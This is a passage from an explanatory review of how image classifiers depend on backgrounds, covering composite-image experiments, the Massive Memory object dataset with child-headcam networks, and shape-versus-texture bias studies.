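### A pairing that is hard for other classifiers too

The backgrounds that are hardest for one classifier may not be hard for any others. Li's main experiment tests whether a difficult set of backgrounds is also difficult for classifiers that weren't used to select it.

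Li sorted the 40 classifiers by ImageNet accuracy, took them two at a time and flipped a coin to assign one to each half, so that both halves had a similar mix of strong and weak classifiers. Li then used one half to choose a pairing, which gives each object a different background. Of the 40,320 possible pairings of eight objects with eight backgrounds, Li took the one on which this half was least accurate: cars on clouds, buses on concrete walls, dogs on sky, trucks on sea, cats on grass, airplanes on buildings, horses on snow and trains on trees.

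The other half of the classifiers labelled pictures from this pairing and from 200 random ones. Every pairing uses the same cut-outs and background crops, and only which cut-out goes with which background changes. So unusually difficult objects, for instance, would lower accuracy on all the pairings equally.

On the original photographs, accuracy fell from 49.8% on the random pairings to 42.4% on the hardest of the 40,320 candidates. This exaggerates the drop, because choosing the hardest pairing also selects for chance quirks of the photographs. After Li allowed for this, the drop could have been as small as 1.3 points, less than the 3-point minimum Li had set for a meaningful result.

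Li therefore repeated the test on 1,600 new photographs, keeping the same pairing. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, from 50.3% to 43.7%, with a lower bound of 4.2 points on the fall. On a third set of photographs, it fell by 7.1 points. This is good evidence that the pairing is hard for classifiers other than the ones used to choose it, although many of the 40 were trained on the same ImageNet photographs and so may share weaknesses.

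Most of the 6.6-point drop comes from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks at sea. On the new photographs, airplanes lost 22.9 points compared with the random pairings, and trucks lost 13.9. Averaged over the eight objects, these losses make up about 4.6 points of the drop, so a benchmark built on this pairing would largely test those two combinations. When Li removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and sea, the hardest pairing of the remaining objects and backgrounds lowered the score by 3.0 points, though the true figure could be as low as 0.6.

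Li also searched for the hardest background for each individual cut-out, rather than for each kind of object. These backgrounds lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on the original photographs, far more than the pairing did. The drop was only 2.8 points with new photographs of the same kinds of objects and backgrounds in the same positions, so most of the extra difficulty came from particular photographs. The often-quoted 87.5% from ImageNet-9 also came from a search over individual pictures, so it may depend on those pictures to a similar degree.

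All the classifiers in the tested half lost accuracy on the hardest pairing. On the new photographs, VGG-16 lost 11.5 points and a newer network, FocalNet-B, lost 1.8. Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy generally lost less, consistent with the loose trend in the older ImageNet-9 results.

High ImageNet accuracy helped much less on the composites overall. EVA Giant, the strongest of the 40 classifiers, scores 88.9% on ImageNet but scored only 53.8% across the 64 combinations. VGG-16 scored 49.6%, although its ImageNet accuracy is more than 15 points lower than EVA Giant's.

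### How much of this is due to pasting?

To check for the effects of pasting, Li pasted each object back onto its own background. Li left a classifier out of the main result if its number of correct answers on 800 such pictures differed by more than eight from its number on the 800 originals.

Six of the 20 classifiers in the tested half failed this check on the new photographs. Surprisingly, four of them did better after the pasting. PoolFormer-S24 got 26 pictures right that it had previously got wrong, and 9 wrong that it had previously got right. The exclusions made little difference to the conclusion, because the fall for all 20 classifiers was 6.9 points.

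The check counts only the net change, so a classifier can pass even if pasting changes many of its answers, as long as the gains and losses balance. It also can't detect problems that arise only on a different background, such as the mismatch in lighting, colour or sharpness that can occur when a car is cut from a street and pasted onto the sea.

The comparison between pairings partly addresses this gap, since the random pairings also put objects on backgrounds from other photographs. Li also tried softening the edges of the cut-outs and trimming them by one pixel, and the fall hardly changed. These checks don't rule out a lighting mismatch that is particularly bad for airplanes on buildings.

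### Real, abstract and generated backgrounds

A grey background was easier than 58 of the 64 combinations in Li's table, and none of the other six was clearly easier than grey. In ImageNet-9, the main ResNet-50 also classified objects more accurately against black than against random backgrounds. A wrong scene therefore tends to reduce accuracy more than having no scene, and accuracy on a blank background is likely to overestimate accuracy in unfamiliar places.

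Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, put ImageNet cut-outs on real backgrounds (photographs of scenes and textures) and on white, black and random noise. Their dataset contains 434,121 pictures, including unaltered ones. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, was the most robust of the popular models they tested, but its performance still declined by 6.4% on the real backgrounds. Many classes were strongly tied to particular backgrounds, so here too there are large differences between classes that the average doesn't show.

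A third option is to generate the background. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) kept the object from a real photograph and used an image generator to draw a new scene around it from a written description. Unlike cutting and pasting, this method can take the object's outline into account when creating the background.

They report that their new backgrounds lowered classifiers' performance by an average of 13.64% relative to a baseline method. When they adjusted the generator's inputs to make a classifier fail, the drop was 68.71%. The larger drop is another worst-case result because the method searches for a damaging background.

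The choice of photographs may also have affected both numbers. Malik and colleagues started with pictures that a group of seven networks already classified with high accuracy. Similar networks would start close to their best possible score, so almost any change to the pictures could only lower it. This makes the percentages hard to compare with those from ImageNet-BG, which also uses different pictures and backgrounds.

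CounterAnimal, as Li describes it, compares unedited photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds. Photographs that were hard for one family of networks trained on pictures and captions were also hard for other networks. This agrees with Li's finding about composites, but here pasting can't be the cause.

The disadvantage of unedited photographs is that each shows a different animal. An animal in an unusual place may also be further away, partly hidden or in an unusual pose, and any of these could lower accuracy. A result is more convincing if it appears in both composites and unedited photographs.

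### When the background is worth using

These results make it seem that classifiers should learn to ignore the background. The opposing view is that context is useful evidence, which classifiers should use robustly instead of discarding. The loss of 12 to 16 points on blank fills gives this view some support, although the strange look of the pictures may cause part of the loss.

The invented cows and camels show how using context could work. In that example, 95 of 100 camels and 5 of 100 cows stood on sand, so an animal on sand was 19 times as likely to be a camel. If the animal's appearance and the ground provide independent evidence about the species, the two sets of odds can simply be multiplied:

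odds of cow to camel = odds from the ground × odds from the animal's appearance

If a cow on sand is in clear view and its appearance favours "cow" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1, in favour of "cow", so the sand does not change the answer. If the animal is a distant brown shape that favours "cow" by only 3 to 1, the combined odds are 19 to 3, or about 6 to 1, in favour of "camel". That answer will sometimes be wrong, but a classifier that ignored the sand and answered "cow" would be wrong about six times in seven.

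This works only if the odds of seeing each animal on each kind of ground are up to date. If the camera moves to a beach where cows and camels are equally common, the sand is no longer evidence for either animal, and the brown shape is probably a cow. A classifier that still used the old odds would misidentify the distant animals but still recognise the clear ones.

Context is worth using when the pictures will come from the same places as the training photographs, especially if the objects are small, blurred or partly hidden. It is risky when the places will change or when unusual cases matter most. For example, the fact that cows usually stand in fields is little help in recognising a cow on a motorway.

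A classifier that used context in this way would keep most of its accuracy when a clearly visible object appeared on the wrong background. Li's airplanes are centred and span more than half the width or height of the picture, yet the classifiers lost 51 points when the background changed from grey to a building. Such a large drop is hard to defend as a sensible use of context, particularly as photographs of airplanes with buildings are common.

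## What is the Massive Memory dataset, and what have models shown on it?

The Massive Memory dataset contains colour photographs of everyday objects on white. Psychologists assembled it to study human memory, and researchers have since used it to test neural networks, particularly those trained on video from a camera worn on a child's head. One such network did poorly on it. The missing background is one possible reason, but there are several others.

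### Pictures collected for a memory experiment

In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed 14 adults pictures of 2,500 objects, for three seconds each, in a 5.5-hour session. The participants then looked at pairs of pictures and had to pick the one they had seen before, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a new kind of object, 88% when it showed a different object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

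A person who remembered only "a door" could choose between a door and a teacup, but would have to guess between two doors. The high scores on the harder pairs therefore show that people had stored details of the pictures. These scores aren't a human benchmark for classifiers, because participants didn't have to name the objects.

Brady and colleagues chose isolated objects to remove contextual cues, which might have helped people in earlier memory experiments. *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects* (Konkle, Brady and colleagues, 2010) describes one such experiment by Vogt and Magnussen. People studied more than 400 photographs of doors and could then tell a studied door from a new one with about 85% accuracy. Performance dropped by 20% when the experimenters edited out the light fixtures, window signs and other details around the doors.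 People seem to have partly remembered the surroundings, much as a classifier can recognise a cow by its pasture.

Konkle and colleagues tested how well people remember objects when they have to remember many of the same kind. They showed 18 adults 2,800 pictures, including 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 objects from each of 200 categories. The participants then chose between an object they had studied and a new one from the same category. Accuracy was 89% when they had studied one object from the category and 82% when they had studied 16, a loss of about two points for each doubling.

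Many categories in the dataset have exactly 17 pictures because this design needs 16 to study and one to serve as the new object. During the study session, participants also had to press a key whenever a picture repeated, and Konkle and colleagues used separate categories for that task. Another 40 categories have only 16 pictures, probably because the key-press task needed no new object for comparison.

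### What the dataset contains

Brady Lab's *Stimuli* page offers the pictures for academic use. The collection has four main parts:

| Part | Contents | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unique objects | 2,400 objects, each of a different kind | Filling the long study session |
| Exemplar pairs | Two objects of the same kind | Testing memory for which object it was |
| State pairs | One object in two states or poses | Testing memory for the object's state |
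| Object categories | Many objects of each kind, with 16 or 17 in the largest categories | Testing memory for one object among many similar ones |

Brady and colleagues gathered 2,600 unique objects and set aside 200 for the pairs with a new kind of object. That may be why Brady Lab's download has 2,400.

Tests of models mostly use the object categories, since these have enough pictures of each kind to train on some and test on others. Papers on models often call them "Konkle objects", after the first author of the 2010 paper. The number of pictures differs from paper to paper. There are 200 categories of 17 pictures and 40 of 16, so the total is

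200 × 17 + 40 × 16 = 3,400 + 640 = 4,040

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, use all 4,040 pictures. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, report 3,406 pictures in 200 classes. That is six more than the 3,400 pictures in the 17-picture categories, so at least one of their classes must hold more than 17. They may have merged some categories or added pictures from elsewhere. The six extra pictures will hardly affect accuracy, but using 200 categories instead of 240 could, and so could the test setup, so two scores on "Konkle objects" may not be comparable.

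### Ratings of how similar the objects look

*MM-MDS* (Hout, Goldinger and Brady, 2014) added ratings of how similar the objects within each of the 240 categories look to people. (This is Kyle Brady, not Timothy Brady, who worked on the memory experiments.) Participants saw all the pictures from one category on a screen and dragged them so that more similar objects were closer together. Between 15 and 24 people arranged each category.

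Hout and colleagues combined these arrangements using multidimensional scaling, which fits the distances on a single map to everyone's arrangements as closely as possible. They used the map to rank all the pairs of pictures in each category by similarity (136 pairs for a category of 17 pictures, 120 for one of 16). They also ranked the pictures by how central they are on the map, as a measure of how typical they are of their category.

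To check that the maps reflected more than chance, the researchers compared real participants with simulated ones who placed the pictures at random, using 20 of the categories. On average, the maps accounted for 35% of the variation in the real participants' distances and 11% in the simulated participants' distances. So people agreed to some extent about which objects looked alike, but much of the variation was individual.

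Researchers can use the ratings to check whether a network fails mainly on unusual examples, such as an atypical teddy bear. They don't measure whether a bowl looks like a basket, because participants compared objects only within a category. This limits the ratings' use in tests where the wrong answers come from other categories.

### What is the same in every picture, and what varies

Every object has the same white background, so a classifier can't use the background to infer the label. The images also lack neighbouring objects and anything that would indicate real size. In an ordinary photograph, the water and the paddler show that a kayak is large, but on a white background, a kayak and a key can appear the same length.

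The objects themselves vary in almost every way. Konkle and colleagues point out that dominoes all have the same shape while leaves vary widely in shape, and that pumpkins have similar colours while stamps do not. Hout and colleagues mention that the butterflies differ mainly in colour, whereas the teddy bears also differ in posture, clothing and whether they are holding something. A picture can also contain two things, such as a pair of shoes.

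The pictures for the 2008 experiment came from a commercial photo library and Google Image Search and had no standard camera angle or lighting, so the viewpoint and shading also vary. Materials vary too, since a bucket may be metal or plastic. The share of the frame that an object covers depends on its shape, so a pen leaves far more white background than a ball.

A classifier that names the objects correctly could be using any of these properties. The state pairs are the most tightly controlled part of the set, because both the object and the background stay the same. If a model labels the two pictures in a pair differently, the cause must be the change of state or pose.

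### Why use these pictures to test models?

The practical reasons are simple. The dataset is public, and it covers hundreds of kinds of object.

Pictures of single objects on white are also useful for testing models of how children learn. Psychologists typically test whether infants know a word by saying it, showing a few pictures and recording which one the infant looks at. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, chose single objects on white because they resemble the pictures in such experiments. This lets researchers test a model trained on a child's surroundings in much the same way as they test a child.

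The pictures are useful for this purpose because they look nothing like a home video. An infant who has learned "spoon" in the kitchen can often pick out an unfamiliar spoon in a laboratory, and the pictures test whether a network can do the same.

### Networks trained on a child's view of the world

Orhan and Lake trained networks on SAYCam, which is video from cameras that three children wore on their heads. The children usually wore the cameras for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Some networks were trained on video from a single child and others on all 472 hours. The child known as S contributed the most, 194 hours.

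The networks received no labels. The method that worked best, DINO, trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same frame.

Backbones were tested on the Massive Memory objects with a linear readout that chooses among 240 categories. The readout was trained on half the pictures, about eight per category, and tested on the other half. Because it learns the categories from pictures on white backgrounds, the test measures how much information about isolated objects the backbone's output contains. The backbone doesn't need to have learned to connect any object with a word.

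Orhan and Lake give the accuracy on these objects only in a graph. The percentages in their text are averages over nine tasks, which also include recognising places and tracing the outlines of objects. These percentages are relative to the score of the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet. The backbone trained on child S's video scored 70%, as did one trained on a tenth of ImageNet. An untrained backbone scored 19%.

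### CORe50 and the 2% figure

One of the nine tasks, CORe50, controls the background differently. Its videos show 50 everyday objects turning and moving, each against the same 11 backgrounds, with about 300 frames per object on each background. Orhan and Lake trained the readout on six of the backgrounds and tested it on the other five.

The Massive Memory objects fall into 240 categories and all appear on a white background, so a model that used only the background would be right about one time in 240, or 0.4%. Orhan and Lake note that a model responding mainly to the background would score close to 2% on CORe50. This figure is easy to misapply to Massive Memory because it comes just after their description of the Massive Memory objects. In CORe50, every object appears on every background, so the background doesn't help identify the object, and guessing is right one time in 50.

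CORe50 tests the readout on familiar objects against new backgrounds, while the Massive Memory test uses new objects on the same white background. A network could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a network whose output changed greatly with the background might still separate kinds of object when they were all on white, but fail to recognise a familiar mug on a different table.

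Orhan and Lake conclude that the networks trained on headcam video are more sensitive to the background than the one trained on ImageNet. They base this on the CORe50 scores and on maps of which parts of a picture the networks weight most heavily. The CORe50 scores alone would be weaker evidence because the objects also rotate and move, so a low score could come from the change in viewpoint rather than the background.

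Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet also gave less weight to the object. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may have to see objects against a large and varied set of backgrounds before it learns to separate the two. This would make sense for a child's video, where the same chair stands in the same room for months. But a small part of ImageNet has fewer objects as well as fewer backgrounds, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the difference. Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their nine-class networks and saw no noticeable effect on the background gap.

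### Drawing the missing half of an object

Orhan and Lake also used the Massive Memory pictures to test networks that generate images. They gave each network the top half of a picture and had it fill in the bottom half. A network trained on child S's video usually matched the colour, texture and rough outline of the object, but did badly on details such as a dog's legs. The network trained on ImageNet was much better at such details.

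Orhan and Lake scored the results with the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real ones, so lower scores are better. The network trained on child S's headcam video scored 55.1 and the ImageNet network 24.0. They then trained both networks further on half of the Massive Memory pictures and tested them on the other half. The headcam network improved to 31.5, while the ImageNet network barely changed, at 23.5.

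A network trained only on the same half of the Massive Memory pictures scored 33.1, almost as good as the headcam network's 31.5. Most of what the headcam network needed for this test could therefore be learned from about 2,000 pictures of objects on white, without any video from the child. This means the headcam network's improvement doesn't show that it already knew a lot about objects and only had to adapt to a new style of picture.

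The distance also depends on the whole picture, including the white background, so a network trained on rooms and gardens may have scored worse simply because it didn't continue the white cleanly.

### Words learned at home, tested on white

Vong and colleagues trained a network called CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning) to connect words with images. They used the 61 hours of child S's recordings for which they had transcribed speech, which gave 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. They estimate that this covers about 1% of the time the child was awake between 6 and 25 months of age.

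CVCL has one part that turns a frame into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance occurred together, and less similar when they did not. The training data doesn't label which object a word refers to. If "ball" often occurs when a ball is in view, the list for "ball" should gradually become more similar to the lists for frames that show balls.

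In each trial, CVCL gets a word and four images, one of which shows what the word names. It picks the image whose list of numbers is closest to the word's. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Vong and colleagues ran this test on frames from the child's own recordings, with 22 words, and on Massive Memory objects, with 64 words. For comparison, they also tested a CVCL trained on shuffled data, so the utterances no longer matched the frames, and a network whose image part had random, untrained weights. A third comparison was a linear readout trained with labels on a fixed, pretrained image network. The last was CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

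| Network | Child's own frames, 22 words | Objects on white, 64 words |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL, shuffled data | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL, untrained image part | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| Linear readout, trained with labels | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

CVCL's accuracy on white is closer to chance than it may appear. Suppose that the network either knows the answer or guesses among all four images. If it knows the share k of the answers, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

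k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For the child's own frames, k is about 49%, and for the objects on white it is about 13%. This is a crude model, since a real network may rule out one or two of the images, but it shows how much of the 34.7% could come from guessing.

CVCL's accuracy also varied widely between words. It scored above 50% on 16 of the 64, so if all the words count about equally, it must have averaged less than 30% on the other 48 to give an overall figure of 34.7%. Still, it scored above 25% on 58 of the 64, whereas a network that guessed would do so on only about half. Some of what CVCL learned therefore carries over to isolated objects, though very little for most words.

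Accuracy varied just as much between pictures of the same thing. Vong and colleagues show examples for butterfly, bucket, button and spoon. For three of these words, CVCL got at least one picture wrong every time, but got its best picture right between 60% and 87% of the time. All the pictures have the same white background, so the differences must come from the objects or from the other images that appeared beside them.

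Ke and colleagues tested CVCL again in 2025, using the same kind of four-way test on their 200 classes, and called its performance on these objects "relatively weak". They also used the pictures to assign words to CVCL's units.

### What a low score can mean

The two tests differ in much more than the background, so the fall from 61.6% to 34.7% does not measure how much CVCL relies on the background. Only five words appear in both tests: ball, basket, cat, chair and crib. Several words in the test on the child's own frames, such as "kitchen", "room", "floor" and "sand", refer to places or surfaces, and a network is right to recognise a kitchen by its surroundings.

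CLIP's scores are a further reason for caution because they changed in the opposite direction, with CLIP doing far better on objects against a white background than on the child's frames. Many web pictures resemble the Massive Memory photographs, as Vong and colleagues point out, but few resemble a blurred view from a toddler's head. The change in score between the two tests therefore depends heavily on the network's training data.

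There is good evidence that CVCL sometimes learned the surroundings instead of the object. In the recordings, people mostly mention the child's hands while the child is playing with sand, so CVCL came to associate the word "hand" with sand, and its lists for the two words ended up close together. When a network has learned a shortcut like this, testing it on a white background removes its only clue to the word. But "hand" isn't among the 64 words in that test, so it can't explain any of the low score, and we don't know how many of the 64 have the same problem.

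Less direct evidence comes from the network with an untrained image part, which scored 38.0% on the child's frames, 13 points above chance, with some success on "sand" and "car". It probably used simple properties such as the overall colour of the frame, and it fell to chance on white backgrounds. A network that can't recognise objects can therefore achieve some of the accuracy seen on the child's frames, and CVCL may have benefited from the same clues.

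Other explanations don't involve the background. Some of the 64 words are rare in the recordings. "Ball" occurs in 481 training examples, but "desk", "fan", "kayak", "crib", "pizza" and "tricycle" occur in only three each. Speech is also a poor substitute for labels, because people often talk about things that aren't in view. Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled example is worth at least seven examples of natural speech.

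The objects differ too. Vong and colleagues mention the crib as a concept whose frames all look much alike, which tended to make a concept easier for CVCL. A child usually sleeps in one crib, in one room, so a few examples may be enough to recognise it there, but they help little with a crib of another colour, seen from another side. A network can fail on the new crib because it learned one particular crib, even if it used nothing from the room.

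The headcam frames also look different from the Massive Memory pictures. They have low resolution, are often blurred by movement, and show objects from a toddler's height, cut off by the edge of the frame or half covered by a hand. The Massive Memory pictures show whole objects clearly. Their white background may also interfere with recognition by a network trained on video from a home.

The linear readout scored 90.7%, so the image network's output must contain enough information to tell most of these objects apart, even on a white background. CVCL lacked a link between that information and the right word. But the readout learned its links from labelled pictures of this type, so its success doesn't show why CVCL's links failed. CVCL may have linked the word to the room or to one particular crib, or to hardly anything because the word was so rare.

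Separating these causes would take two more tests. One would cut the child's own ball, chair and cat out of the frames and place them on white. Only the background would change, so a large fall in accuracy would point to the missing background or to the strangeness of the white. The other would paste Massive Memory objects into frames from the child's home. If CVCL still failed with a familiar kind of background, the main problem would be the unfamiliar objects. Both tests would need to control for the effects of cutting and pasting, and they would be small because the two datasets have only five words in common. But they would change one thing at a time, unlike the comparison between 61.6% and 34.7%.

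## With the background gone, can shape be told from texture and colour?

A cow cut out and placed on a white background keeps its outline, coat texture and colours. If a classifier names it correctly, we know that it can recognise the cow without the pasture, but not which of these features it used. The same is true of the pictures in the Massive Memory dataset. To separate shape from texture and colour, researchers have to change the object as well as the background.

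One way to tell is to remove an image feature and see how far accuracy falls. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) compares people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes AlexNet, VGG-16 and the ResNets. It starts with 160 pictures of objects on white, ten in each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. People and networks did as well on greyscale versions as on the colour originals, so neither needed colour for these objects. But the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the difference was larger still on drawings of the edges.

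The networks may have done poorly on silhouettes and line drawings because they needed texture, or because they had trained on photographs and these kinds of images were unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore designed a second test, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another ("cue" here means an image feature). Geirhos and colleagues made these images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. They took the shapes from the 160 objects on white and the textures from 48 other pictures, mostly close-ups of skin or fur for animals and crowds of identical objects, such as rows of bottles, for man-made things.

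They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total (16 × 16 × 5). In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which leaves 1,200 where shape and texture conflict. All four networks in the study had correctly classified every source picture.

The score counts how often the answer matches the shape and how often it matches the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

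Suppose a network gives the shape category for 180 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 540, and some other category for the remaining 480. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 540) = 25%, since the other 480 answers don't count.

Now suppose that further training makes the network worse at recognising textures, so that it gives 180 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 960 others. Its shape bias is 180 / 240 = 75%, although it recognises no more shapes than before. The score is relative, so it can rise because a network has become better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

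In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. This network's shape bias was 81%. They concluded that the bias towards texture came from the training photographs rather than the network's design.

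### The texture covered the background too

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so when a cat is given elephant skin, the same texture also covers the background, which was originally white. A test meant to compare an object's shape with its texture therefore also had a background that favoured the texture answer.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, removed this background texture in steps. They laid a white mask over everything outside the object and varied its opacity, α, from 0 to 1. For each background pixel,

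new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × white

On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a background pixel of 100 becomes 60 + 102 = 162 when α is 0.4. An α of 0 leaves the original cue-conflict image unchanged, and an α of 1 makes the background pure white. The six values of α tested were equally spaced, and the object's pixels stayed the same throughout.

They also changed the task to resemble an experiment with children. A psychologist shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name such as "dax", and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the object with the same shape over one with the same texture, size or colour.

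For the networks, each trial used three pictures. The first, called the anchor, might be a cat with elephant skin. The shape match would be the same cat with a different texture, and the texture match would be a different object with the same elephant skin. Tartaglini and colleagues compared the lists of numbers that the network produces for each picture just before its final layer. If the anchor's list was closer to the shape match's than to the texture match's, they counted a shape decision, and otherwise a texture decision. Shape bias is the share of all trials with a shape decision. Every trial gives one decision or the other, so no trials are dropped and choosing at random gives 50%.

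With the original backgrounds, nearly all the trained networks strongly favoured texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 2% of trials. As the background faded to white, shape bias rose in every model. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using the DINO method, reached nearly 100%. Vision transformers, including a version of CLIP, reached between 70% and 80%, as did a network trained on the headcam video of child S. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached only slightly above 50%.

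### What this overturns

The near-100% result calls for some caution because the shape match contained the same cat in the same position at the same size. A network could rate two such pictures as similar just because many of their pixels coincide. Even ResNet-50s with random, untrained weights showed a rather strong shape bias.

Tartaglini and colleagues checked this by shrinking the objects and placing them at random positions on a white background. Shape bias varied more between models but stayed above 50% for all of them. In a further experiment with simple, unfamiliar shapes and textures, shape bias was lower, and some models favoured texture when the shapes were large. So a white background doesn't guarantee a preference for shape.

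The matching task also differs from a classifier's usual task of naming objects. Tartaglini and colleagues report in a footnote that they saw a very similar pattern when they repeated the first experiment with the original naming task on the networks trained with labels. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, give figures for the original naming task. They kept the original formula, used an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and changed only the test images.

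They report the shape bias and the share of images on which the network gave either the shape or the texture answer. Multiplying the two gives the share of all images with a shape answer, which the original score hides:

| Test images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
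| White behind the object | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Removing the background texture raised the network's share of shape answers from 14% to 44%, so the rise in shape bias is not just a result of losing texture answers. Because shape bias is a relative score, it can rise even when the network recognises fewer shapes. This happens in the last two rows, where shrinking the object from half to quarter size slightly raises the shape bias.

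These results undermine the claim that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 simply prefers texture to shape. With the same weights, the network favours texture by almost four to one on the original images but shape by two to one when the background is white.

The difference between people and networks still stands. People also saw the original images, with texture all over the background, and still had a shape bias of 96%. This may be partly because they answered by clicking on small icons that showed the outline of each category. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that these icons may have steered people towards shape.

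Tartaglini and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the networks have trouble separating the object from a background with the same texture. If so, the original experiment partly measured reliance on the background. A person can see where the cat ends and the elephant-skin background begins, but a network that can't do this has far more evidence for an elephant than for a cat.

### Silhouettes filled with another object's surface

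The background can't fully explain texture bias, because some networks have favoured texture even on plain white. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object, on a white background, with the texture of another, such as a cat's silhouette with elephant skin. The networks' texture bias was weaker than in the main test but didn't disappear.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of picture in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, with surfaces from other objects. A teapot, for example, had the surface of a golf ball, and a camel had a zebra's stripes. They showed the pictures to VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16.

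For each picture, Baker and colleagues compared the probabilities that the network gave to the shape's label and the texture's label. The texture's label got the higher probability on 23 pictures and the shape's label on 17. But the shape's label got the higher probability on 14 of the 20 man-made objects and only 3 of the 20 animals, so the overall result depends heavily on the mix of objects. The researchers suggest that a network may learn to give texture less weight for things like sofas, which come in many fabrics, and more weight for leopards, whose coats vary less.

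The network's first choice was the shape's label for five of the 40 pictures, the texture's label for four, and neither for the other 31. The cue-conflict formula would count only the nine pictures where the network chose one of the two labels, giving a shape bias of 5/9, or 56%. Comparing the probabilities of the two labels on all 40 pictures gives 17/40, or 43%. The network therefore appears to favour shape by one measure and texture by the other.

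Filled silhouettes favour texture more than Wolff and Wolff's own masked images do. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside the object, such as the line between a cat's leg and its body. Filling a silhouette erases these contours, whereas style transfer keeps many of them. A filled silhouette therefore tests only the outline, which is one part of an object's shape.

Baker and colleagues also tested photographs of 20 glass figurines, nearly all on plain backgrounds. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the right label first for any of them. Several wrong answers were glass or metal kitchen objects, such as "water jug" for a peacock. The glass replaces the animal's texture with a misleading one. Still, a child can recognise a glass elephant from its shape on first seeing one, and the networks clearly couldn't do this with the figurines.

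In another experiment, they disrupted each object's overall shape but kept its local pieces of contour. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they instead altered the contours locally and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. So "shape" covers at least two image features, and these networks could use small stretches of edge without using how those edges were arranged.

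### When shape, texture and colour are equally easy to see

A network might favour texture because of its design, or because texture was the easier clue in the pictures. Wolff and Wolff tested this with artificial pictures in which they controlled how easy each clue was to see. They drew three shapes, three textures and four colours (as circles), and put two of these ten items on a black background in each picture.

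Wolff and Wolff treated each pair of items as a class. A network might learn, for example, that a plus sign with a wavy texture is class 1 and that a blue circle with a triangle is class 2. They would then show it a plus sign with a blue circle. Answering "class 1" meant it had followed the plus sign, and answering "class 2" meant it had followed the colour. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine sets of five classes, trained ResNet-18s on each set, and recorded how often the networks followed each item.

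The networks tended to follow whichever item covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff made the large items small and the small items large, the preferences reversed. With size controlled, the networks showed no strong preference for shape, texture or colour. They also followed an item less when its appearance varied within a class, when it resembled an item from another class, or when it was missing from some training pictures.

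These were small networks trained only on simple drawings, so the study is weak evidence of what a network trained on ImageNet has learned to use. It also placed the items side by side, whereas a real cow's texture and colour are on the cow itself. But the effect of size fits the cue-conflict results. A texture that fills the whole picture has many more pixels than the outline of a cat, and shrinking an object reduces its area faster than the length of its outline.

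### Shape bias in 2025 and 2026

Some recent researchers have tried to raise the score, and others have looked for a better test. The highest reported scores come from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and Lu and colleagues imitated this by degrading the training pictures and then gradually restoring them. In their main version, each pass through the training pictures stood for two months of life, up to the age of 25.

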